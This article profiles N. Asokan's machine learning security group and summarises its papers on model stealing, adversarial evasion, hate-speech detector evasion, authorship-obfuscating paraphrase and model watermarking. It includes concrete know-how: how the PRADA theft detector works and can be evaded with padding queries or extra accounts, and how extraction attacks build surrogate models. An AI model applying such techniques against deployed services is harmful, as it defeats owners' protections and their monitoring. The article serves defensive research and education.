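# N. Asokan's doctoral students and collaborators in machine learning security

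## N. Asokan's research group and the problems it studied

N. Asokan, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, leads the Secure Systems Group, which has members in Canada, Finland and Sweden. Part of the group has worked on machine learning since about 2015, first using it to catch attackers and later studying attacks on it. A machine learning model is a program that derives its behavior from examples instead of hand-written rules. An attacker may fool a model, copy it, or use it to learn about the people whose data trained it. Five of Asokan's doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher wrote many of the group's papers on these attacks. They repeatedly studied how an owner can show that somebody copied a model and what happens when the owner applies several defenses to the same model.

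### The group and its aim

Asokan worked in industry before he became a professor. His *A Brief Introduction to Secure Systems Group @KTH* lists three years at IBM Research, fourteen at Nokia, where he built up the security research team, and a professorship at Aalto University, near Helsinki, from 2013 to 2019. He moved to Waterloo in the fall of 2019 but kept an adjunct post at Aalto and continued to supervise students there, so some later Finnish theses have a supervisor in Canada. In January 2026 he also became a part-time visiting professor at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, where he holds a Wallenberg Chair (KTH, 2026). The term is five years. He plans to build the Stockholm branch around two postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students, and one of his criteria for success is that a new assistant professor at KTH can take it over.

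The Secure Systems Group aims to build systems that are secure, easy to use and cheap to deploy. Each of these goals is much easier to reach without the other two. Together they set a fairly strict standard for machine learning defenses. A defense that lowers a model's accuracy by several points, or doubles the cost of training it, probably won't be deployed.

According to the Secure Systems Group's *ML Security at SSG* (2023), the group first used models to detect phishing websites, intruders among internet-connected household devices, and fraud on a payment platform. Its members then noticed that the model was the core of many products, and asked how secure the model itself was. Mika Juuti's doctoral thesis spans both periods. The first part concerns keyless locks, which open when a radio signal suggests that the key is near. A thief can defeat them with two relays that carry the signal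 over a longer distance. Juuti and his colleagues built STASH, an Android app that uses a device's motion sensors to estimate whether the user has walked up to the lock, since a thief with a relay cannot manipulate those sensors. The rest concerns attacks on classifiers, including ways to fool and steal them.

### Six researchers

According to Aalto University's *Information security researchers need to anticipate the next step of an attacker*, in a typical year around 2019 the group had two or three postdoctoral researchers, five to ten doctoral researchers and a few younger students, so the six people in the table are a selection. The Waterloo dates come from the Secure Systems Group's *Team* page and Duddu's CV. Atli's dates come from her CV; she now uses that name, but her 2022 thesis is under Atli Tekgul.

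| Researcher | Role in the group | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Mika Juuti | Doctoral researcher at Aalto, then postdoctoral researcher at Waterloo | Defended his thesis in August 2019; at Waterloo 2019–2020 |
| Tommi Gröndahl | Doctoral researcher at Aalto | On the group's papers from 2018 to 2021 |
| Buse Gul Atli Tekgul | Doctoral researcher at Aalto | September 2018 – August 2022 |
| Sebastian Szyller | Master's and doctoral student at Aalto, visitor at Waterloo in 2022 | Doctorate in 2023 |
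| Vasisht Duddu | Master's student, then doctoral student, at Waterloo | From September 2020; thesis in June 2026 |
| Samuel Marchal | Postdoctoral researcher, later research fellow, at Aalto | On the group's papers by 2017; thesis advisor to Atli Tekgul |

They had different backgrounds. Gröndahl was a cognitive scientist who had studied language at the University of Helsinki. According to Aalto University's *Technology that's better at detecting hate speech may also increase security risks*, he had no background in security and joined after a summer internship helping to run user studies. Duddu had already worked on copying models as an intern in India in 2017. Atli Tekgul had written a master's thesis on detecting intruders in network traffic.

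Szyller went to Intel Labs after the doctorate and returned to Aalto as an assistant professor in September 2025, according to Aalto University's *I want to make machine learning more dependable and resilient to attacks*. Atli Tekgul worked at Nokia Bell Labs and is now an assistant professor at Linköping University in Sweden. Juuti became a data scientist at Finland's Social Security Institute, according to InfoconDB's *Mika Juuti*. For some of the Aalto years, Marchal was both a research fellow in the group and a senior data scientist at the security company WithSecure, according to Marchal's *Two perspectives on fast AI adoption and its security risk*. By August 2024 Marchal was leading a research team at VTT, a Finnish research center, as the slides of Marchal's *Cybersecurity at VTT* (2024) show.

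Counting the group's results by thesis would count some of them twice, because the Aalto theses are collections of papers with an introduction, and the papers have several authors. Atli Tekgul's *Securing Machine Learning* (2022) contains six papers. She is first author of four, Juuti of one and Szyller of one. Szyller's paper presents DAWN, a method for marking a model so that its owner can recognize copies, and is also central to Szyller's own thesis. Atli Tekgul, Szyller, Juuti, Marchal and Asokan wrote another of the six, on whether copying large models is a realistic threat. Two of these theses may therefore agree on a point because both report the same experiment.

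### A company that sells predictions

Suppose a company sells a service that classifies photographs of moles on human skin. It gathered 100,000 photographs, paid dermatologists to label each with one of ten conditions, and trained a neural network *f* on them. A clinic sends a photograph *x* over the internet and gets back *f*(*x*), which is either the name of one condition or a list of ten probabilities. This kind of interface is called a prediction API. The company doesn't share the training photographs, the network's structure or the millions of numbers inside it.

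A company has good reason to protect its models from theft, because a thief avoids the cost of building them. In *Conflicts Between ML Security/Privacy Techniques*, Szyller and Asokan list these costs: gathering the data, labeling it, hiring people who know which training method to choose, and training the model.

Hiding the model behind an API does not fully protect it, because every answer carries some information about *f*. A dishonest client can send photographs *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, record the answers, and train a second network *g* on the pairs. The company's model supplies the labels, so the client doesn't need a dermatologist. This attack is called model extraction, or model stealing, and *g* is called the surrogate model. The attack succeeds to the extent that *g* agrees with *f* on new photographs, even if the two networks differ internally.

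A client who has the surrogate can stop paying or open a cheaper rival service, as Aalto University's *Public defence in Computer Science, M.Sc. (Tech) Sebastian Szyller* explains. Such copying is not always theft. In *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, Asokan (2025) cites press reports of OpenAI's complaint that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied ChatGPT. He also notes that deriving one model from another may become a business that model owners want, and points to OpenAI's own service for doing so. Owners who license some copies still need to recognize unlicensed ones.

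A surrogate also helps with evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. The attacker looks for a change *d*, no larger than some limit *r*, for which *f*(*x* + *d*) differs from *f*(*x*). The altered input is called an adversarial example. Asokan's *Confidence in AI*, a talk for a general audience, gives the example of a school bus that a network labels an ostrich after a faint pattern is added to the picture. Similarly, a patient who wanted an insurance payment could alter a photograph of a harmless mole so that the service returned "melanoma", even though any doctor would still see a harmless mole. Finding *d* through the API alone can take a great many queries. With a surrogate, the attacker can compute *d* directly and then try it on the real service, because adversarial examples often carry over between models that do the same task.

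Membership inference threatens the patients rather than the company. The attacker already has a person's photograph and wants to know whether it was among the 100,000 used for training. The online text *Privacy in machine learning* explains that models tend to be more confident on examples from their training data, especially if they are overfitted, meaning they have learned those examples too closely. An unusually confident answer therefore suggests that the photograph was in the training data. If all the training photographs came from patients at a cancer hospital, a correct guess reveals that the person was a patient there.

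Each of these attacks has its own defenses. Against evasion the standard one is adversarial training. At each step the company takes a training photograph *x* with its correct label *y*, searches for the change within the limit *r* that does most damage to the current model, and trains the model to give the correct label anyway. Written out, it looks for the parameters *θ* that minimize the average over the training set of

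max over |*d*| ≤ *r* of loss(*f*_θ(*x* + *d*), *y*).

The inner search makes training slower, and the finished model usually does somewhat worse on ordinary photographs.

Differential privacy limits what the model can reveal about any single training record. Take two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one photograph. A randomized training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outcomes,

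Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including one patient's photograph can make any outcome at most about 10.5 percent more likely. With ε = 5, it can make an outcome up to about 148 times as likely, so the guarantee is weak. In practice the company would cap each photograph's influence on each training step and add random noise, which again reduces accuracy.

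Neither method stops copying. An owner can try to prevent extraction, slow it down, or detect it from the pattern of queries, as the group's detector PRADA does, but Asokan concluded in 2025 that the current solutions are not effective. The remaining option is to deter copying through ownership verification, which the group also calls model ownership resolution. This is a procedure for showing that a suspect model derives from the owner's model.

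The company can plant an identifying feature in its model or look for one that is already there. To plant a watermark, it might add a hundred photographs of teapots to the training set, all labeled "melanoma". These photographs are called the trigger set. If a rival's service also labels nearly all of them "melanoma", the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A fingerprint is a property the model already has, such as a characteristic pattern of mistakes or traces of its particular training data. The company tests whether the suspect model has it too. Fingerprinting doesn't affect the model's accuracy and can be used on a model that is already on sale. But the company has to show that honest competitors' models, which may have been trained on very similar photographs of moles, do not share the property by accident.

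The company behind the API may also claim that its training photographs cover all skin tones, but customers and regulators cannot check this if they can see neither the photographs nor the model. Property attestation provides evidence that lets them check such a claim without seeing either. One way to produce this evidence is to use a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or change.

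### Describing the attacker

Whether the company's service is secure depends on who is attacking it. In his talks, Asokan draws the whole path from the data to the client and asks where on it the attacker sits and what the target is. A client may want the model or the training data. A supplier of photographs may include mislabeled ones to corrupt the model. Someone who wrote a software library used in training may have hidden code in it, and the firm that hosts the service may be collecting the clinics' photographs.

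An adversary model is a description of an attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. According to Asokan, it should specify whether the attacker has some of the training data, other data of the same kind, or only artificial data, and whether the attacker can look inside the machine learning model or only query it. It should also specify how many queries are allowed, whether each can depend on earlier answers, and whether the attacker follows the protocol while trying to learn too much or breaks its rules.

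Small differences in the assumed attacker can change whether a defense works. Suppose an extraction attack on the mole classifier needs 50,000 queries, and the company allows each account 1,000 a day. One person with one account needs fifty days, and the company may well notice. A competitor with a hundred accounts needs half a day. The same limit is a decent defense against the first attacker and nearly useless against the second. A paper that reports only that the limit "works" omits how many accounts the attacker is assumed to have, which a buyer needs to know.

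Juuti told Aalto University that attackers adapt their behavior to evade protection, and called the result "a real cat-and-mouse game". Asokan objects to treating such "adaptive" attackers as a special case. He cites Kerckhoffs's principle, the nineteenth-century rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. On this view, a defense is weak if it fails once the attacker learns how it works.

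How strong an attacker to assume is harder to settle, and two of the group's graduates lean in different directions. For a workshop at KTH in April 2026, Atli Tekgul argued that many academic attacks assume an attacker who can alter inputs freely or send unlimited queries, whereas the protocols and radio physics of a real mobile network rule some of these attacks out. At the same workshop, Szyller argued that most defenses have passed only empirical tests, which are never complete, while differential privacy gives a bound that holds in the worst case. The two positions are compatible but lead to different research. Atli Tekgul's approach is more useful to a telephone company deciding what to protect first, and Szyller's to a regulator who must approve a system before anyone knows who will attack it. No guarantee as strong as differential privacy is available for most of the attacks on the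 mole classifier, so the company would have to rely on tests and be careful about what they covered.

Such tests usually cover one kind of attacker at a time, but a real service faces several. The Secure Systems Group's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026) uses adversarial training as its example of a defense interaction, because it may make membership inference easier. A company that trains its classifier to resist altered photographs, and then tests it only with such photographs, will miss this side effect.

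## How classifiers are fooled and copied, 2018 to 2021

Mika Juuti's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Access Control and Machine Learning*, begins with the keyless locks that the STASH app protects. In *STASH*, Juuti, Vaas and colleagues (2016) moved the proximity check to the user's device, which releases its credentials only after confirming that it is near the lock. The device uses motion sensors and its owner's earlier routes. According to Aalto University, the researchers tested the app in controlled settings. Those tests leave open how well it would work when someone comes home by a different route.

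A classifier has no second source of evidence like this, because it receives only the input, which the attacker chooses. The later part of Juuti's thesis covers attacks that fool or copy image classifiers, tests of hate speech detectors, and a program that writes believable fake restaurant reviews. According to Aalto University, the group built the review program to estimate how many such reviews automatic detection could catch.

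### Detecting a thief by the spacing of queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) began with better ways to steal a model. It assumed an attacker who has only a few real images, ten per class in the main tests, and must generate the rest. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the real images and uses it to compute new ones that lie closer to the boundaries between classes. The target model's API labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the surrogate on them and repeats the process. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had already published an attack of this kind. Juuti and colleagues tuned the surrogate's training settings more carefully and pushed each new image toward a randomly chosen class so that the queries were more spread out.

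They tried the attacks on two models, one trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and one on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. With about 100,000 queries, their surrogate reached 97.9 percent agreement with the digit model, compared with 95.1 percent for Papernot's attack. On traffic signs, a version of their attack that randomly shifts the colors of the images reached 62.5 percent, compared with 16.9 percent for Papernot's. Returning only the class name, without probabilities, reduced agreement by at most three percentage points in a test with only real images, but it made the surrogate less useful for evasion.

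Since limiting the answers did so little, the second half of the paper turns to the queries. PRADA, the detector, does not judge any single query. It looks at how far apart a client's queries are. Suppose a client sends the mole-classification service a photograph *x* and the model answers "melanoma". PRADA then does the following:

1. It measures the distance from *x* to each photograph in a stored set of the client's earlier "melanoma" queries and keeps the smallest, *d*. For images this is the ordinary Euclidean distance between pixel values.
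2. It adds *d* to a list *D*, which covers all of the client's queries whatever their class.
3. If *d* is larger than a threshold for that class, *x* joins the stored set. The threshold is the mean of the distances recorded for the set minus one standard deviation, and it can only rise. Near-duplicates stay out, so the set grows slowly.
4. Once *D* holds more than 100 distances, PRADA drops those more than three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the rest. If the result *W* is below a limit δ, it raises an alarm.

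The Shapiro–Wilk test measures how closely a set of numbers follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its result is

*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ *d*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)²,

where *d*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest distance, *d̄* is the mean, and the constants *a*ᵢ come from the values one would expect in a normal sample. *W* lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit.

Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between natural queries to be roughly normally distributed, as they are between random points in a box. However, PRADA records the distance to the *nearest* stored query, which need not be normal even if the distance between random pairs is, so the case for the method rests mainly on its test results. In Papernot's attack, the thief makes a synthetic image by changing each pixel of an old one by a fixed amount. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If each changes by 0.1,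 the new image is always 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 away from the old one, and the list *D* develops a spike at that value.

The researchers measured false alarms by simulating thirty honest clients with 6,000 queries each and counting the blocks of fifty queries that contained at least one alarm. The table also includes an attack by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, which starts from random images. The first four rows give the number of queries before detection.

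| | Digits, δ = 0.95 | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Signs, δ = 0.87 | Signs, δ = 0.90 | Signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot's attack | 120 | 120 | 430 | 430 | 430 |
| Random-class attack | 140 | 130 | missed | missed | 440 |
| Color-shift attack | – | – | 550 | 480 | 440 |
| Tramèr's attack | 5,560 | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| False alarms | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1%, without image sequences |

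PRADA caught both of the earlier attacks without a false alarm. It missed the paper's own random-class attack on the traffic-sign model, which took such large steps that the distances happened to resemble natural ones. Raising δ to 0.94 catches this attack, but it also causes many false alarms on the series of very similar pictures that a car sends as it drives toward a road sign. The 0.1 percent false-alarm rate therefore excludes these series, which is a problem because cars are likely users of a traffic-sign classifier.

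PRADA's short detection times don't always mean that it catches a theft early. These attacks start with real images, about 100 for the digits and 430 for the signs, and PRADA detects them soon after the synthetic images begin. By then the attacker can already train a surrogate on the real images. That surrogate reaches only 32 percent agreement for the signs, so the alarm comes in time to be useful, but it reaches 82.9 percent for the digits, so most of the theft is done before the alarm.

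Juuti and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows the algorithm and even the value of δ. Such an attacker can add useless queries whose distances fill in the rest of the bell curve. Hiding a 1,600-query version of Papernot's attack on the digit model took 14,274 extra queries, and across all the tests evasion required 3 to 10 extra queries for each useful one. These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers chose suitable distances without producing images to match them, and the simple methods they tried for producing such images failed.

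An attacker could evade PRADA more easily by opening more accounts. PRADA examines each client separately and runs its test only once it has more than 100 distances, so sixteen accounts sending 100 queries each could carry out the 1,600-query attack without being tested.

### Copying with ordinary photographs

An attacker with plenty of real images can copy a classifier without synthetic ones. Knockoff Nets, an earlier attack by Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and colleagues, sends the API a large number of ordinary photographs that may be unrelated to its task. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues, whose team included all four PRADA authors, acknowledged that PRADA does not apply to this attack. They reproduced the attack and examined how serious a threat it was.

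The researchers trained five victim models and queried each with 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of images in 1,000 categories. Each victim returned its full list of probabilities for each photograph. For the surrogate, they took a network that somebody else had already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the victim's outputs.

They also built a detector to act as a filter in front of the API. It is a second classifier, trained on the owner's training data and 90,000 ImageNet photographs to separate the owner's kind of image from everything else. The last two columns of the table show how it performed on new ImageNet photographs and on queries from honest users.

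| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Share recovered | Attack queries caught | Honest queries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 74.6% | 72.2% | 0.97 | 63% | 56% |
| 200 bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 0.91 | 93% | 93% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 71.1% | 53.5% | 0.75 | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% | 0.97 | 99% | 99% |
| Animals and vehicles | 94.6% | 88.2% | 0.93 | 96% | 96% |

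The attack did worse under less favorable conditions. When the traffic-sign model was a small network trained from scratch, the surrogate recovered only 0.59 of its accuracy. That model also differed in its architecture and training method, so it's hard to say how much each change mattered. In a separate set of runs, when the API returned only the class name, recovery for the bird model fell from 0.71 to 0.23, while recovery for traffic signs hardly changed. Atli and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, since a single name out of 200 leaves out more information than a single name out of five. Their figures only partly fit this explanation, because recovery for the model of animals and vehicles, which has just ten classes, still fell from 0.75 to 0.57.

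The filter checks each query separately, so spreading the attack over many accounts doesn't help the attacker. The filter works well for specialized services but poorly for general ones. For the classifier of 256 kinds of object, it would reject almost half of the legitimate queries, because the victim's photographs look much like ImageNet's.

An attacker who knows what the classifier is for can exploit the same weakness. A competitor who sends photographs of moles to a mole classifier looks like a clinic, so a filter that checks whether the images show moles will let them through. Atli and colleagues argued this without testing it, but it is hard to see how such a filter could avoid the problem. They concluded that a service selling large numbers of cheap predictions cannot stop a capable attacker, and recommended more work on watermarks and fingerprints, which at least make it riskier to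 use a stolen model openly.

OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek shows that owners of far larger models now worry about copying too. A filter like this one would do little for a chatbot's owner. Customers ask about everything, so there is no narrow range of honest queries to compare against, and a competitor can learn a great deal from ordinary questions.

### What text classifiers respond to

Tommi Gröndahl's 2021 thesis compares methods for classifying and rewriting text. According to Aalto University's *Defence of doctoral thesis in the field of Computer Science*, its main result is that text classifiers, including complex ones, mostly rely on simple features such as the presence of certain words.

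Much of the evidence comes from research on hate speech detection. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven published detectors, ranging from a simple statistical model that counts short runs of characters to recurrent neural networks. They evaluated the six two-class detectors by F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. These detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on data like their training data, but between 0.11 and 0.51 on other collections. When the researchers trained every design on the same data, the differences between designs mostly disappeared. On Wikipedia comments, the simple model scored 0.86 and the neural networks 0.85 and 0.87.

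In one check, they gave five detectors texts that were offensive but not hateful. Four labeled most of these as hate. The fifth correctly passed 89 percent of them, but this score was misleading because, on average, more than 40 percent of the words in each sentence were missing from its vocabulary, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text.

Small automated changes that left the meaning clear to a human reader got hateful text past all seven detectors, to varying degrees. Character-based models held up better than word-based models, and adversarial training helped only partly. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that the data and the labeling criteria matter more than the model's design. Today's language models learn from vastly more text, so the comparison between designs may not apply to them. Model size has little to do with the labeling problem, which arises because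 people disagree about what counts as hateful.

Gröndahl found a similar difficulty in research on lie detection, where several studies had trained classifiers to separate deceptive from honest writing. Accuracy reached about 80 percent in one series of experiments. If lying left a trace in a person's style, the same clues should turn up across different kinds of text. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, reviewed the clues and found that they often conflict. Five studies linked deception to heavy use of words like "I" and "we", and four linked it to light use. Both are plausible, since someone inventing a hotel stay may write "I" a lot to sound like a real guest, or avoid it for lack of anything to describe. The classifiers had probably learned what liars in one collection of texts happened to write about.

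Gröndahl and Asokan therefore suggest that deception leaves no stylistic trace independent of content, and that a detector should compare what different texts claim. Their literature review can't rule out an undiscovered trace, but it is a good reason to distrust any general "lie detector" for text.

Evading a classifier can also protect the writer. A government or an employer may use a classifier to work out who wrote an anonymous complaint. In *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) treat that classifier as the attack and evasion as the defense. An author in class *C*₁ wants to turn a text *T* into *T*\* so that the adversary's classifier *P* gives *P*(*T*\*) ≠ *C*₁ and *T*\* keeps the meaning of *T*.

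The second condition, preserving the meaning, was harder to meet. The three neural systems they tested did so only when the output was identical to the input. Their own system, ParChoice, combines several kinds of paraphrase. It turns active sentences into passive ones, swaps words and phrases using two large databases, and adds or removes common misspellings. It then uses a surrogate of the adversary's classifier to select the version closest to the style the author wants to imitate. With five candidate authors, imitation succeeded up to 75 percent of the time.

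ParChoice preserved meaning better than its rivals, though some of its rules can still change it. One treats "can" and "might" as interchangeable, so it could turn a whistle-blower's "I can prove this" into the much weaker "I might prove this".

A more serious problem is that the adversary may also have ParChoice. The adversary can run it on other texts and add the results to the training data to teach the classifier to recognize authors despite the paraphrasing. This adversarial training defeated ParChoice and the three neural systems, usually with little loss of accuracy on ordinary text. It failed when ParChoice chose among its paraphrases at random, but the author can then no longer aim for a particular style.

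Gröndahl did not think researchers could improve moderation without also improving censorship. "The techniques are the same," he told Aalto University. He also argued for combining neural networks with hand-written rules, because the networks of the time often changed a sentence's meaning when they rewrote it. That advice is now more dated than the rest of the thesis, since current language models paraphrase far better.

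### Later careers

Juuti was working at Huawei in Helsinki when he defended his thesis, shortly before he moved to Waterloo. An undated speaker biography lists his later post at the Social Security Institute, so it is unclear whether he still works there.

Gröndahl went back to linguistics, where he had begun a second thesis before joining Asokan's group. For a while he had worked half-time on each thesis. He finished the linguistics one at the University of Helsinki under the name Tommi Buder-Gröndahl. In *Grammar, Concepts, and Interfaces Across Languages*, Buder-Gröndahl (2023) argues that bilingual people translate by inferring one concept from another rather than by finding two words with the same meaning.

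The Research Council of Finland awarded €216,134 to a Tommi Gröndahl for the project *Linguistic interpretation of leading methods in natural language processing*, for 2022 to 2025, according to Research.fi. The project's aim is to find out whether neural networks contain units such as words and phrases. The Research.fi record doesn't mention either thesis, but the name, field and dates fit, so the grant is very probably his.

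Samuel Marchal co-authored both extraction papers. When the second appeared, Marchal was already splitting the week between Aalto and F-Secure, whose corporate business later became WithSecure. Marchal has been a research professor at VTT since November 2025.

Marchal's public advice is mostly about what companies take from others when they build AI systems. Marchal's *Addressing AI security risks* gives the example of spammers who report their own messages as "not spam", so that filters trained on those reports let more spam through. A model that a company downloads and adapts may also contain a backdoor, which the adapted model is likely to inherit.

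On this view, the safest course is to control everything from the data to the finished model, but few companies can afford it. Marchal offers three alternatives: use only data and models of known origin, keep an inventory of every component, and test outside components before using them. But there are few trusted sources, an inventory helps only after somebody has reported a flaw in a component, and a test can easily miss a backdoor that responds to a single unusual input.

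Training from scratch, the expensive option, may also make a model harder to copy, a benefit that Marchal does not mention. In the Knockoff Nets experiments, the traffic-sign model built on a public network was much easier to copy than the one trained from scratch. But the latter was less accurate, at 91.5 percent against 98.1, so an owner would have to decide whether the protection was worth the additional mistakes.

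## Proving who owns a model, 2019 to 2026

Sebastian Szyller, who worked on both PRADA and the Knockoff Nets study, built on their results in a 2023 thesis, *Ownership and Confidentiality in Machine Learning*. According to Aalto University's summary, Szyller focused on ownership verification because neither detection nor prevention can stop a well-equipped attacker. Proof of theft mainly deters thieves who want to sell the copy openly, since those who keep it for private use have little to fear.

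### Wrong answers as evidence

Ordinary watermarks often don't survive extraction. The company in the earlier example can train its mole classifier to label teapots "melanoma", but if the thief never sends it a teapot, the surrogate may never learn that mistake. The thief chooses the queries and trains the surrogate, so the owner controls only the answers.

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) watermarks a model's answers. It sits in front of the API and answers a small share of queries wrongly, and the owner records these errors as the trigger set. If a thief trains a surrogate model on the answers, the surrogate learns the errors too.

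The thief must not be able to predict which answers are wrong. Yet the same photograph must always get the same answer, or the thief could find the errors by asking twice. DAWN meets both conditions with a keyed hash, a function that combines an input with a secret key and returns a number that looks random to anyone without the key. The number has 256 bits. If *h*(*x*) is the first half, read as a whole number, DAWN gives a wrong answer when

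*h*(*x*) < *r* × 2¹²⁸,

where *r* is the share of queries that the owner wants to mark. All values of *h*(*x*) are equally likely, so at *r* = 0.5 percent a thief who sends 100,000 photographs gets about 500 wrong answers. The second half of the number determines what each wrong answer will be. It is the key for shuffling the probabilities of the likeliest classes, so "melanoma" might come back as "harmless mole".

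Changing a single pixel changes the hash completely, so a thief could send slightly altered versions of each photograph and discard any photograph that got inconsistent answers. To prevent this, DAWN can hash a coarse summary of the photograph, taken from a middle layer of the owner's network, instead of the pixels. In a test on handwritten digits, at least 85 percent of the trigger inputs survived such a check when the alterations were small. For simplicity, the main experiments were run without this step.

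The owner publishes hashes of the model and of each client's trigger set on a public, time-stamped list. If the owner later finds a suspicious service, a judge whom both sides trust runs the test. The judge confirms that the trigger set is on the list and that the owner's model gives different answers from the planted ones, then sends the trigger inputs to the suspect's API. In the main setup, the suspect model counts as a copy if it gives the planted answer more than half the time. The suspect can still win by showing that the hash of the suspect model was on the list first.

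An innocent model could also pass this test by luck. Szyller and colleagues assume that it gives the planted answer with probability 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of classes. With *n* trigger inputs, the chance that it matches more than half of them is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) (1/*m*)ᵏ (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all *k* > *n*/2.

With ten skin conditions and 109 trigger inputs, a model that was not stolen would match about 11 of the triggers, and the probability that it matches 55 or more is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. A service with a million clients has a million trigger sets to test, so the probability of at least one false match is up to a million times larger, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. That is still below 2⁻⁶⁴, so the paper reports a confidence above 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴.

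The owner needs fewer than the 500 wrong answers in the example. If a thief sends 100,000 queries, 109 are enough for a ten-class model and 27 for a model with 256 classes. Across the six models in the paper, the share of planted wrong answers ranged from 0.027 to 0.426 percent. Accuracy fell by about the same amount, which the paper rounds to 0.03 to 0.5 percent. The researchers then stole all six models, three with the synthetic-image attack from the PRADA paper and three with Knockoff Nets. The surrogates gave the planted answer for 71 to 100 percent of the trigger inputs, so the judge would have identified every one as stolen.

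The assumption about luck is less safe for models with many classes. DAWN takes its wrong answer from the classes that the owner's model ranks as most likely, and a rival model that wasn't stolen might make the same mistake. If a rival of the 256-class model did so for 10 percent of the trigger inputs instead of 0.4 percent, its chance of failing a 27-input test would be about 1 in 18 million. With a million trigger sets to try, the chance of a false match could reach 5 percent. A larger trigger set would solve this, but the owner's model would give more wrong answers.

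Honest clients get wrong answers at the same rate, because DAWN cannot distinguish them from thieves. At 0.5 percent, a clinic that sends 1,000 photographs receives about five deliberately wrong diagnoses. Szyller and colleagues found that a thief with unlimited real images can remove the watermark by training the surrogate further or extracting it again. They name medical imaging as a field where thieves usually lack the data to do this. But a deliberately wrong answer in that field can do serious harm, so the mole company probably shouldn't use DAWN.

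An attacker can defeat PRADA by opening extra accounts, but this helps much less against DAWN, because DAWN's answer depends only on the photograph. Identifying every colluding account is harder, because each needs a large enough trigger set of its own. To identify 35 colluding accounts for the 256-class model, DAWN would have to answer almost 1 percent of queries wrongly.

### Realistic attackers and shared training

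Buse Gul Atli Tekgul, another of DAWN's authors, based a 2022 thesis on what an attacker can realistically do. It describes an evasion attack on image classifiers that is as effective as the best earlier ones and about a thousand times more efficient. Another attack ruins the performance of agents trained by trial and error, such as game-playing programs, without changing their internal state. The thesis applies the same standard to defenses, including watermarks for models that several parties train together.

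In federated learning, many devices train one model together without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to some of the devices, and each trains it on its own data and sends back the updated version. The server averages the results and starts another round. Phone makers use this method to improve keyboards and voice recognition. Every participant receives the full model, so a dishonest one can take it without an extraction attack. The owner never sees the training data and so can't mix a trigger set into it.

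Tekgul, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *WAFFLE*, considered adding the watermark before or after this process. If the owner adds it before, later training mostly erases it. In their tests with 100 simulated devices, the finished models classified only 27 percent of the trigger set as intended on handwritten digits and 15 percent on small color photographs, where proof of ownership required 47 percent. If the owner waits until the end, a thief can keep the nearly identical model from the round before, which has no watermark. WAFFLE instead has the server briefly retrain the model on the trigger set after every round, so that every copy carries the watermark. The trigger set consists of 100 images of random noise, each with a colored pattern that stands for one class, so the owner needs no real data to make it.

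The finished models gave the assigned labels to about 99 percent of the trigger set. Tekgul and colleagues report that watermarking increased computation by 3.2 percent and reduced accuracy by 0.17 percent, although the loss was 0.63 percentage points in one of their eight comparisons. To remove the watermark from the photograph model without badly damaging the model, at least 10 percent of the participants would have had to pool their private data.

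WAFFLE's trigger images are noise with a colored pattern and look nothing like photographs, so a thief can leave the watermark in place, detect strange queries and change the answers to them. How well this works depends partly on the thief's data. When all participants held similar data, a single thief could recognize 64 of the 100 trigger images while misjudging only 0.8 percent of ordinary ones. That would leave 36 matches, too few to prove ownership. Tekgul and colleagues reply that participants' data usually differ a lot in practice. In that case, a lone thief's filter wrongly flagged 53 percent of ordinary images, which would make the stolen service useless.

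An owner may also want to protect the data itself. Radioactive data, a method by Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues, slightly changes some images in a dataset while leaving their labels correct. The changes shift the images' internal representation in a secret random direction. A model trained on these images tends to become biased in the same direction. The owner can look for this bias in the model's weights or, with only API access, check whether the model does better on the marked images than on the originals.

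In *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, Tekgul and Asokan (2022) tested these checks on datasets of different sizes. They also tested a stronger version of the full-access check that uses the marked images themselves.

| Dataset | Full access, original check | Full access, marked images | API only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 5,000 images each | Worked | Worked | Worked |
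| 10 classes, 500 images each | Failed | Failed | Worked |
| 30 classes, 500 images each | Failed | Worked | Worked |
| 50 classes, 500 images each | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| 100 classes, 500 images each | Worked | Worked | Worked |

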